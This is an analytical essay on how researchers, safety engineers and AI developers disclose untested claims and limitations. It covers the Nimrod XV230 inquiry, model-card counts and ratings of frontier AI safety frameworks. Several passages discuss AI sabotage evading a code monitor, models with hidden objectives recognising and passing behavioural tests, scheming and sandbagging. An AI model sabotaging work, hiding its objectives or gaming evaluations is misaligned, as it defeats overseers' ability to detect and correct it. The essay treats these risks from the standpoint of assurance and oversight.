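Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close to testing whether reviewers penalise papers for admitting limitations, but doesn't settle it. For *BAGELS*, Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) collected the limitations stated in thousands of papers, along with reviewers' comments on 2,802 NeurIPS papers, to test how well language models extract limitations. Researchers could use records like these to check whether papers that admit more weaknesses get lower scores, but the result would be hard to interpret, because a paper with more flaws has more to admit and deserves a lower score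 anyway. Keserlioglu and colleagues studied only accepted papers and proposed comparing them with rejected ones, which would raise the same problem. A fair test would send reviewers the same paper with and without an admission. The Yavchitz trial did roughly this with abstracts, and readers rated rigour no lower when limitations were admitted, but they had no power to reject the papers.

AI reviewers may make it riskier for authors to disclose limitations. *LLM-REVal* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models acting as reviewers focus on the limitations that authors disclose. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) likewise reports that models asked to find a paper's limitations often repeat the ones its authors listed. An author who admits more weaknesses may therefore receive more criticism from an AI reviewer than a less candid author would. NeurIPS is running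 an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models, which may show how common this is. An auditor who relies on AI to read a long risk report could similarly judge a developer more harshly for listing its gaps.

The NeurIPS checklist appeals to authors' self-interest. One copy of its text, *paper information checklist*, says that authors may fear rejection if they admit limitations, but that it might be worse if reviewers discovered one they had left out. This argument matches how readers responded to Hendriks and colleagues' science blog, but it gives authors little reason to admit a weakness that reviewers are unlikely to find.

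### Telling a specific limitation from a ritual one

A limitation written as a formality satisfies the rule but gives readers almost no information about the study. In 2025, Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 papers, 1.4 per cent of the total, whose limitations sections contained no limitations, only other material such as plans for future work. For example, an author might write that extending the method to other languages "remains an area for future exploration", leaving readers to infer that the results apply only to English.

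More often, authors soften a limitation with the statements they put next to it. When they followed a limitation with something other than another limitation, it was a remark about future work 40 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected if the order were random. Admissions that a method had performed poorly came directly after a statement of strong results 23 per cent of the time, against an expected 9 per cent. Neither habit is dishonest, and Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that the order of sentences cannot reveal anyone's intentions. Still, readers may do well to read the admission by itself before the sentences around it.

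Smith and colleagues use three styles of limitations section identified by the writing researchers Lingard and Watling. In a confession, authors apologize for their study's flaws. In a dismissal, they mention a flaw but say it matters little. In a reflection, they work out how the flaw affects what they can claim. Only reflection gives readers much help in deciding how far to believe the results.

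*Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) says that authors should estimate whether a problem made the effect look too large or too small, and by how much, and give their reasoning so that readers can disagree. In one of its examples, researchers studying quality of life among elderly people judged it unlikely that they had selected participants by wealth, because access to healthcare, and so to the study, did not depend on wealth. Because the researchers gave this reason instead of only stating that "selection bias is possible", a reader who knows the local health system can check their argument.

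The following invented examples show the difference, first in two research papers and then in a risk report.

| Ritual | Specific |
|---|---|
| Our findings may not generalise to larger models. | We tested three model sizes, and the benefit halved at each step up. It may disappear in larger models. |
| Other languages remain an area for future work. | We tested refusals only in English. Our claim that the model refuses dangerous requests does not cover other languages. |
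| Monitoring is an area of continuing research. | Nobody has staged sabotage to test our monitoring. If it does not work, we would rate the risk "moderate" instead of "low". |

A ritual limitation, like a general disclaimer, would usually be just as true of a different paper. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* reports that, without special prompting, language models often produce vague criticisms of this kind, about biased data or poor generalisation. A reader could therefore quickly check a report's limitations by giving a model only the title and asking it for likely ones. The reader could have guessed any limitation that appears in both the report and the model's answer. Such a limitation may still be important. For example, "English only" is predictable but sometimes serious.

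A more demanding check is whether the limitation affects the conclusion. Puhan and colleagues recommend that the conclusion reflect how serious the authors think the limitations are, but in ter Riet and colleagues' survey, the conclusions weren't adjusted in more than four in five of the papers with limitations. Some of those limitations were probably too minor to matter. But if a developer admits that it hasn't tested its monitoring, and its overall risk rating would be the same whether or not the monitoring worked, a good report would make clear whether the rating never depended on the monitoring or the developer ignored its own admission.

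Neither check can detect a serious weakness that the authors left out. Puhan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether authors disclose the limitations that matter most, and a detailed account of a small flaw can make a section look more candid than it is. Readers need a second source to find omissions, such as the reviewers' comments that Al Azher and colleagues collected, which often include weaknesses the authors had not mentioned.

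Researchers can also be asked directly about the limitations of their work. In 2002 Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, surveyed researchers about ten papers they had published in the journal. Keserlioglu and colleagues recount that, under direct questioning, the researchers often admitted important weaknesses they had left out of the published article. An auditor with access to a developer's staff could likewise ask the people who wrote each safety claim what they had not tested.

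## Open doubts in safety cases, from aviation to AI

Safety engineers can write a doubt into the argument itself, next to the claim it affects, while scientists mostly put limitations in a separate section that readers can skip. The claims in a safety case depend on one another, so a reader who finds an unsupported claim can trace which conclusions rely on that claim.

### Three ways to mark the same claim

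Suppose a developer wants a model to write code for the company's own research. A small, invented safety case might run as follows.

- **Main claim:** The model is safe enough to write research code.
  - **Intent:** The model is unlikely to attempt sabotage. *Evidence: tests of its behaviour.*
  - **Control:** If it did attempt sabotage, staff would stop it before it did serious harm.
    - **Coverage:** The monitor reads every change the model makes. *Evidence: an audit of the logs.*
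    - **Recognition:** The monitor raises an alarm when it reads sabotage. *Evidence: a year without alarms.*
    - **Response:** Staff can undo a change within an hour of an alarm. *Evidence: twelve drills.*

The recognition claim is untested, because a year without alarms does not show that the monitor catches sabotage. The control claim is true only if the coverage, recognition and response claims are all true. If the recognition claim is false, so is the control claim, and the main claim depends only on the model's good intentions. The table shows how an engineer could mark the weak claim in three notations.

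| Notation | What the engineer writes at the recognition claim | When the mark can go |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped goal | A small diamond, with no evidence listed | When someone attaches an argument or evidence |
| Confidence argument | A pointer to a separate note: "Nobody has staged sabotage, so a year without alarms is weak evidence" | When the note can justify relying on the evidence |
| Defeater | "The monitor may miss sabotage disguised as an ordinary bug" | When a test or argument answers that objection |

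The diamond comes from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments that engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles, evidence goes in circles, and lines show what supports what. A diamond under a goal means that the writer has not developed the argument further. It is quick to draw and easy to spot, but it doesn't show why the argument stops there. The engineer may not have finished, or a good test may exist in another document. The diamond also disappears as soon as the engineer attaches any evidence, including the year without alarms.

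In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon dealt with weak evidence of this kind by splitting the safety case in two. The safety argument covers only the hazards and how the engineers control them, while a separate confidence argument explains why a reader should believe each piece of evidence and each step of reasoning. They call a remaining gap in knowledge an assurance deficit. The split makes the safety argument easier to read, since arguments that mix the two purposes tend to become long and hard to follow. But it also moves the doubt out of the main argument. Somebody who reads only the safety argument sees a recognition claim with evidence attached and may not follow the small pointer to the confidence argument, much as a doctor who reads only an abstract usually misses the limitations.

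A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail, and it stays open until somebody answers it. It can challenge the claim itself (as in the table), the evidence ("the alarm was switched off in March") or the reasoning ("we would have seen no alarms either way"). Because a defeater describes a specific way to be wrong, it often suggests which test to run. For example, staff could stage 50 acts of sabotage disguised as bugs. If the monitor caught all 50, they could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 6 per cent of such acts, since a monitor that missed 6 per cent would catch 50 in a row less than one time in twenty. But they would have tested only the disguises they could think of, so a careful engineer would open a new defeater about the others.

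Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. They proposed expressing confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. An engineer who identifies three defeaters and eliminates them all therefore scores higher than one who identifies five and eliminates three. The count is useful to a team tracking its own progress, but not to an outsider comparing two developers.

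### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air pipe. Designers had created the danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

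The aircraft had a safety case, which British regulations had required for military aircraft since 2002. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with QinetiQ, another company, as independent adviser. When BAE handed over its work, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 per cent were "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe.

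An open hazard is one that nobody has yet shown to be under control, so BAE's reports did contain admitted gaps of a sort. Many were vague, with only a recommendation that "further work" was needed. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer, the ministry, the impression that the task was complete and could be signed off. The review found that the company had deliberately kept from the ministry how many hazards were still unresolved.

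The customer could have found out by reading the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". After that, anyone who looked up the hazard would have found a reassuring rating instead of an open doubt.

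The safety case also contained serious errors that nobody had marked as doubtful. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, lists several. According to the case, the area around the pipe had fire detection and suppression equipment, but this equipment did not exist. The case described the pipe as in use only while the engines started, but it was routinely hot throughout a flight. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

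The people writing the case would not have marked these claims as doubtful in any notation, because they did not doubt them. They assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years. The regulator thinks aircrew would have caught the mistake about when the pipe was in use. But nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. An AI developer that wants a useful list of untested claims may likewise need to ask the engineers who run the monitoring as well as the staff who write about it.

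### What the discovery did to confidence

BAE's reputation suffered badly. The review questioned the company's ethical culture. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, reports that the review called BAE "a company in denial". In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

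Haddon-Cave also lost faith in outsourcing safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them themselves and take back those that industry was already managing. This would have affected every contractor, including any that had been open about its unfinished work. Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil and gas conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

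He was kinder to safety cases as a method. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming the system was safe, and eight years after the review he still called them "invaluable". As Feakins and colleagues point out, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases, and the regulator's manual still requires safety cases and includes a chapter on how they go wrong. Doubts also reached other industries. Murphy, Gilbert and Lewis, in *How Reliable Is My Safety Case?*, cite the Nimrod when they ask how far nuclear operators and regulators can rely on safety cases.

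The Nimrod crash alone cannot show whether BAE would have kept its customer's trust by admitting the open hazards in 2004. There is no comparison case with a candid contractor, and nobody measured how much the ministry trusted BAE before or after the crash. Fourteen people died, and the review found careless work as well as concealment, so nobody can tell how much of the damage to BAE's reputation came from the concealment. The case is also known only because the aircraft exploded. A contractor that disclosed its open hazards and then fixed them would not have faced an inquiry, just as companies that admit a weak control and repair it never appear in a study of restated accounts.

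The Nimrod case shows how an admission can fail to reach the people who need it. The word "Open" was in the reports, but BAE's managers played it down and the people who signed had not read it. A doubt marked in a report can't affect the trust of someone who attends only the presentation.

### Safety work that reassures without informing

The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and it left people more confident without finding the danger. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, treat it as a general problem. They use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, and they find examples in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents. They want to help people investigate how much their current safety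 activities prove. One way is to ask beforehand what result would make anybody less confident, because an activity with no such possible result can only reassure.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a related argument about AI. They call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Developers usually support it by observing how the model behaves in tests, but a model that hid its objectives during testing could produce the same test results as one without hidden objectives.

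In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one would always pass the tests. If a model with a hidden objective would fail half the time, a pass lowers the reader's estimate to about 5 per cent. If it would recognise the tests and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent. In the second case, the reader learns almost nothing from the pass, even if the developer ran the tests honestly and truthfully calls the claim tested.

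Developers who admit a gap should therefore say how likely a test was to find the problem, as well as whether anyone ran one. For example, a defeater could read, "A model with hidden objectives could pass all of these tests." Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias. For hidden objectives they also want evidence from inside the model, but they concede that the techniques for getting it are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. So some defeaters in an AI safety case may have to stay open for years, even if the developer is willing to answer them.

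Marking doubts could also change how assessors read a safety case. Assessors who go straight to the marked claims may find more problems with them, but may also spend less time on the unmarked ones, and the false claim about the Nimrod's fire suppression was unmarked. Accident histories cannot show which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by having assessors review marked and unmarked copies of the same report, after making some of the unmarked claims false.

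### What researchers want AI developers to write down

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start with a risk assessment, as other industries do. Developers would identify the hazards, assess and control each one, and decide how much risk is acceptable, then build the safety case on the results. They also object to gaps in the reasoning in some published examples of AI safety cases. In one, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. That argument would have to include an assumption like "our testers tried as hard as a real attacker would", and leaving it out hides the assumption from readers who might challenge it.

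Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask for more in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that safety cases and system cards may no longer show that anyone understood the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that merely look coherent. Their method requires two documents. The first sets out whether the safety argument is logically sound, how evidence connects it to fact, and where it conflicts with outside knowledge. It also lists simplifications that are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". In the research code example, one would be that staged sabotage resembles real sabotage.

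The second document is a personal statement by whoever makes the decision. They claim to understand the safety case well enough to decide, and give evidence that they can explain it, reason and make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They must also state what they do not understand and whether that matters. Because a named person admits the gap, it is harder to treat as someone else's responsibility. Had this been required for the Nimrod's safety case, QinetiQ's representative would have had to either state in writing that they had not read the reports or lie before signing it off.

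Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They considered the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They raised three timing problems for a claim about taking the agent down: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in robots that customers have bought. These are good defeaters because each is specific to this use and identifies something the company could check or change.

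They report that the method led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the team that proposed the method also carried out the trial. The team has devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet given them to anyone. The trial also did not examine whether outsiders would trust a company more, or judge it more accurately, after reading what the company says it does not understand.

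### When marking doubts becomes a formality

Engineers have long seen safety paperwork that satisfies a rule but helps nobody, and the same could happen to marked doubts. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases written only for compliance and of audits that checked the process rather than the substance. He had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. Such cases also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. On the Nimrod, four hazards in ten were open, so the label alone gave a busy reader little reason to pick out H73. An AI developer could similarly bury its untested monitoring among eighty genuine but trivial gaps.

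Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, described some of these traps in 2008, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats them in its manual. One is that complex, colourful diagrams make people overconfident. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write once the design is final and redesign would cost too much. They admit each flaw and explain it away: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." Developers who begin a safety case only after training a model are likely to fall into this trap, because by then a serious doubt threatens an expensive product.

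A language model can produce fifty plausible defeaters in a minute, with a confident answer to each, so a long list may show even less care than the limitations that some conference papers list as a formality. Feakins and colleagues also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would presumably prefer a single test, such as a staged act of sabotage, to fifty untested defeaters.

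Some habits make it harder to treat a safety case as a formality. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, advised writers to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and to point out where they still need to act. Kelly also wanted reviewers who could attack an argument, a skill that organisations often neglect in favour of the ability to write one. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells staff never to delete a hazard from the log, only to mark it as closed, so an auditor can later ask why somebody closed it. For H73, an auditor could have asked what the project team had learned that led it to change "Open" to "Tolerable".

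## What AI documentation discloses, and how raters score it

Researchers have counted how often AI developers write down their doubts, and several organisations grade developers partly on what they publish. The counts show how common admitted gaps are, and the grades show whether a developer that cares about its score has a reason to admit one. Neither measures whether readers believe a document.

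### How often developers list limitations

The largest early count comes from Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 32,111 models on the site that had a model card in October 2022, out of 74,970. They used keywords to identify the usual sections. About 74 per cent of the cards described how the developer had trained the model, but only 17.4 per cent had a section on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 per cent had one. Training sections were becoming more common and limitations sections rarer.

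Many of the limitations sections would not have helped a reader find an untested claim. In the top 100 cards, 89 per cent of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", which warns people against a use without telling them what the developer tested. Other cards were more specific. One warned that a model for summarising text might ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which a user with long documents can act on.

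A newer count gives a similar figure. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a program that turns a model's public page into a machine-readable list of its components and known risks. The program found limitations for 16.7 per cent of the models and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8 per cent. The two counts cover different sets of models and detect limitations differently, so their similarity does not prove that nothing improved after 2022. The program also probably missed some limitations, because it found a meaningful description for only 211 models, which is hard to believe of models that people use.

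Most of these models come from small teams, and model cards don't need anyone's approval before publication. Liang and colleagues suggest that this lack of peer review is one reason the cards are so uneven, which fits the evidence that journal reviewers prompt scientists to add limitations to their papers. The large AI companies write far longer documents about far more dangerous models, so their documentation needs separate study.

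### New cards and extra downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better documentation affects downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card of about 600 words for each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They then compared the models' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after the uploads with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

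In the second batch, downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 48 per cent, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, slightly less than the 2.4 per cent for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The only gain therefore comes from 16 models, and a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of it.

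Even a solid rise in downloads would be weak evidence of greater trust. A card usually explains how to run the model, so it may help people who already trusted the model. Somebody who doubts a model may download it to check, and an automated program may download the same model every night. The new cards also added many kinds of information at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosing limitations from the effect of adding instructions. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, so users learned nothing from them about whether the model's own developer was candid. Still, the experiment found no sign that fuller documentation drives users away.

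### How many claims have support

*From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, looks at individual claims instead of whole sections. Mahule took 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs language models through standard tests. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale from "unsubstantiated" to "well-supported". The scale is aligned with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

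Of the claims, 38.1 per cent were well supported, 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated, and the remaining 42 per cent or so fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. If frontier developers' documents were similar, a reader who assumed that all unmarked safety claims had good evidence would be wrong about most of them.

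The first figure has an interval of 33.5 to 42.8 per cent, which accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that another rater would set the boundaries between levels differently. Two in five claims are at the middle level, so a slightly stricter or more generous rater could change the result considerably. The overall figure also does not describe developers alone, because the HELM reports come from outside evaluators.

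The scale measures what a reader can check from the document, so it is better at finding unverified claims than untested ones. It would also make a poor target for developers. Suppose a model card makes ten safety claims and supports four of them well. Admitting that three of the others are untested would leave the share of supported claims at 40 per cent, while deleting those three would raise it to 57 per cent, even though readers would know less.

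### Marks for stating an assumption

Some raters do give credit for candour. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks for the safety organisation SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, for a May 2025 policy it has since replaced, and Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent.

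No company came close to full marks on the criterion for what Stelling and colleagues call assurance processes, the measures meant to show that a powerful model will not act against the people who run it. To earn full marks, a company must list the technical assumptions on which those measures depend, such as that the model is not secretly underperforming in tests, or that its written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. The company must also justify the assumptions by stress-testing them and publishing the results.

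| Score | Companies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind | Stated that its assurance depends on assumptions, but did not set them out for each process |
| 25% | Meta | Noted that a deceptive model could make evaluation results unreliable |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Barely touched on the subject |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | Did not mention it |

On this criterion, a company that names an assumption scores better than one that says nothing, and a company that also tests the assumption scores better still. That is a sensible order, but the reward is tiny. The criterion counts for 20 per cent of the score for assurance processes, which count for 30 per cent of the score for mitigation measures. Those make up half of one of the four parts of the overall score. Full marks would therefore add

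0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0075,

or three-quarters of a percentage point. Google DeepMind's half marks were worth less than 0.4 points.

A neighbouring criterion carries twice the weight and comes closer to requiring companies to admit a gap. Companies must say whether their current assurance processes are good enough and, if not, explain when they will need better ones and why they expect to have them in time. No company scored above 25 per cent on this criterion.

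The same evaluation gave little credit for an admission under another criterion, risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds for misalignment were "exploratory", so it had attached no explicit limits on acceptable risk to them. It scored 10 per cent. xAI also had no limit for loss of control, but it scored 50 per cent because it set one for misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Stelling and colleagues were not rewarding xAI for staying silent about the limit it lacked, but Google DeepMind's openness still did not make up for having no limit.

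Companies also lose marks for writing that they "may" do something instead of promising that they will. This makes sense if the purpose is to hold them to their word, but a developer that writes "may" because it doubts it can keep a promise scores lower than one that promises anyway, at least until someone checks whether the promise was kept. Stelling and colleagues, who graded only what the frameworks contained, recognise this problem and note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

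### Two broader indices

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety, from training data and computing power to how people use the finished product. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was just over 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall is probably due to stricter scoring, since the criteria changed between the two editions (Stanford University, 2025) and several indicators are now more demanding (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

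Companies earn credit on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is flattering, including what they did not do. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed for the first time that they had used no human labour to create training data, and Wan and colleagues list this among the new disclosures that raised scores. By the same logic, a company that said it had not run a test would score higher than one that said nothing, provided an indicator covers that test.

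Even so, the largest developers do not compete to be the most open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. IBM scored 95, and the top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may insist on more documentation, though that would not show that they believe it.

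The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves more to judgment. Seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. In the July 2026 edition, the institute praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Alibaba still got a D− overall and an F for risk assessment. The experts had other reasons to mark it down, including its lack of a published safety framework, and because they chose their own weights, the grades don't show how much its disclosure helped.

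Not answering the institute's survey appears to go with worse grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it and have the lowest overall scores. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's score. But companies with few safety practices also have less to report, which probably explains more of the pattern. Z.ai did answer, and scored only 0.01 grade points above Alibaba.

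The two groups of raters also judged different aspects of the same disclosure. In 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development even if its competitors carried on, and published a long explanation. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of how companies could be open about changing their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". Being honest about dropping a promise can therefore still leave people less willing to rely on the company's next one.

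### When admitting a gap costs marks

Whether a developer gains by admitting a gap depends largely on whether raters were already looking for it. Suppose a developer has never tested whether its monitoring catches sabotage. If the rubric includes a question about that test, the developer can't get full marks, but admitting the gap may earn it partial credit. If the rubric has no such question, staying silent doesn't lower the developer's grade, while admitting the gap gives an expert with discretion over the grade a reason to lower it.

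Raters could reduce this penalty by asking every developer about any gap that one developer admits. If one discloses that it has not tested its monitoring, for example, the next edition could ask each developer whether it has tested its own. Competitors that had not disclosed this would then have to answer or lose marks, and the first developer would no longer look worse merely because of its admission. Until then, raters can at least point out that the others have not disclosed whether they have the same gap.

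These scores are judgments under a fixed rubric. They don't measure how much anybody believes a developer, and another rubric can reverse the order. Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for commitments in the frameworks, which put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

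Of the raters in these schemes, the Future of Life Institute's seven experts are the closest to expert readers. But they grade safety practices, not how credible they find particular claims. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the experts who valued Alibaba's disclosure trusted Alibaba's other statements more.

A company can also earn transparency points for an admission that should lower readers' confidence in one of its claims. Raters would learn more about deserved trust by checking whether the claims of high-scoring companies pass outside tests more often.

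### Audit cards

Admissions are hard to compare when each developer chooses its own headings. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes six standard entries to accompany every evaluation, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. The entries cover who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout the card. An invented card for the monitoring claim might look like this.

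| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Who | The team that built the monitor |
| What | Whether the monitor catches sabotage in research code, until a new model replaces this one |
| How | A year of logs without an alarm. Nobody has staged sabotage |
| Access | All the logs, but no staff time for staging attacks |
| Integrity | The team reports to the manager in charge of the release |
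| Review | None, because the logs contain trade secrets |

Fixed headings make omissions easier to notice, though they cannot show whether an entry is true. If another developer leaves the third entry blank, a reader can see that immediately, whereas in an ordinary report the reader would first have to think of the missing test.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving each entry or principle 0, 1 or 2 points. Limitations averaged 1.30, and 18 of the reports mentioned some. Assumptions averaged 0.56. The lowest averages were for access, at 0.35, and for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, at 0.15. Readers could often learn that an evaluation had limits, but usually not whether its evaluators had enough access to do a better one or a financial reason to be lenient.

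Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so a reader's view of the company's candour could depend heavily on which one they read. The admissions varied in quality too. Staufer and colleagues found that a report on Cohere's Aya model discussed weaknesses in the evaluation methods in detail, while an OpenAI system card covered only limits on what the evaluators could examine, such as classified information.

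A report can earn full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and justifying the omission. This is the most generous treatment of an admitted gap in any of these schemes. Staufer and colleagues set out to measure only how thoroughly evaluators report, and the rule suits that purpose, but anyone who took the score for a measure of safety would be badly misled. The monitoring card above, for example, could score well even though the monitoring is untested.

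Tools can also fill standard entries with boilerplate. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 542 appeared to be template text that tools had added automatically. This does little harm when the tool has measured the model's carbon emissions. But a tool that completed the limitations entry this way would produce a list that looked candid but gave readers no information.

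### Assurance levels

An audit card describes what the evaluators did, but readers still have to decide whether to believe it. Brundage and colleagues address this by proposing four assurance levels, which grade how much an audit relies on the company's word. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company instead of one system.

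The levels could help readers interpret an admission that a test was never run. At the lowest level, an auditor might have little evidence beyond the developer's statement. With more access, the auditor would have a better chance of finding a failed test that the developer had hidden.

Printing the audit level beside the findings could also stop readers from comparing developers only by the number of gaps listed. Suppose one developer's first-level audit lists one untested claim, and another's second-level audit lists five. The first developer may look safer only because its auditor saw less. If the levels were shown, readers would at least have reason not to treat the two lists as equally complete.

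Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions and conditions they depend on, and to expire automatically when those no longer hold. For example, if a developer tested its monitoring on last year's model and then replaced that model, its claim about monitoring might become untested again. Under this proposal, the auditor's approval would lapse even if the developer didn't disclose the problem.

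Audit cards and assurance levels are still mostly proposals, and they are not fully independent of each other or of the rating schemes. Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper worked on both the audit cards and the auditing paper, which also had contributors from SaferAI and the transparency index. The shared view that developers should disclose more is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups. An assurance level is also itself a claim, and an auditor could overstate how much it checked. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body modelled on the PCAOB to hold them accountable.

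## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

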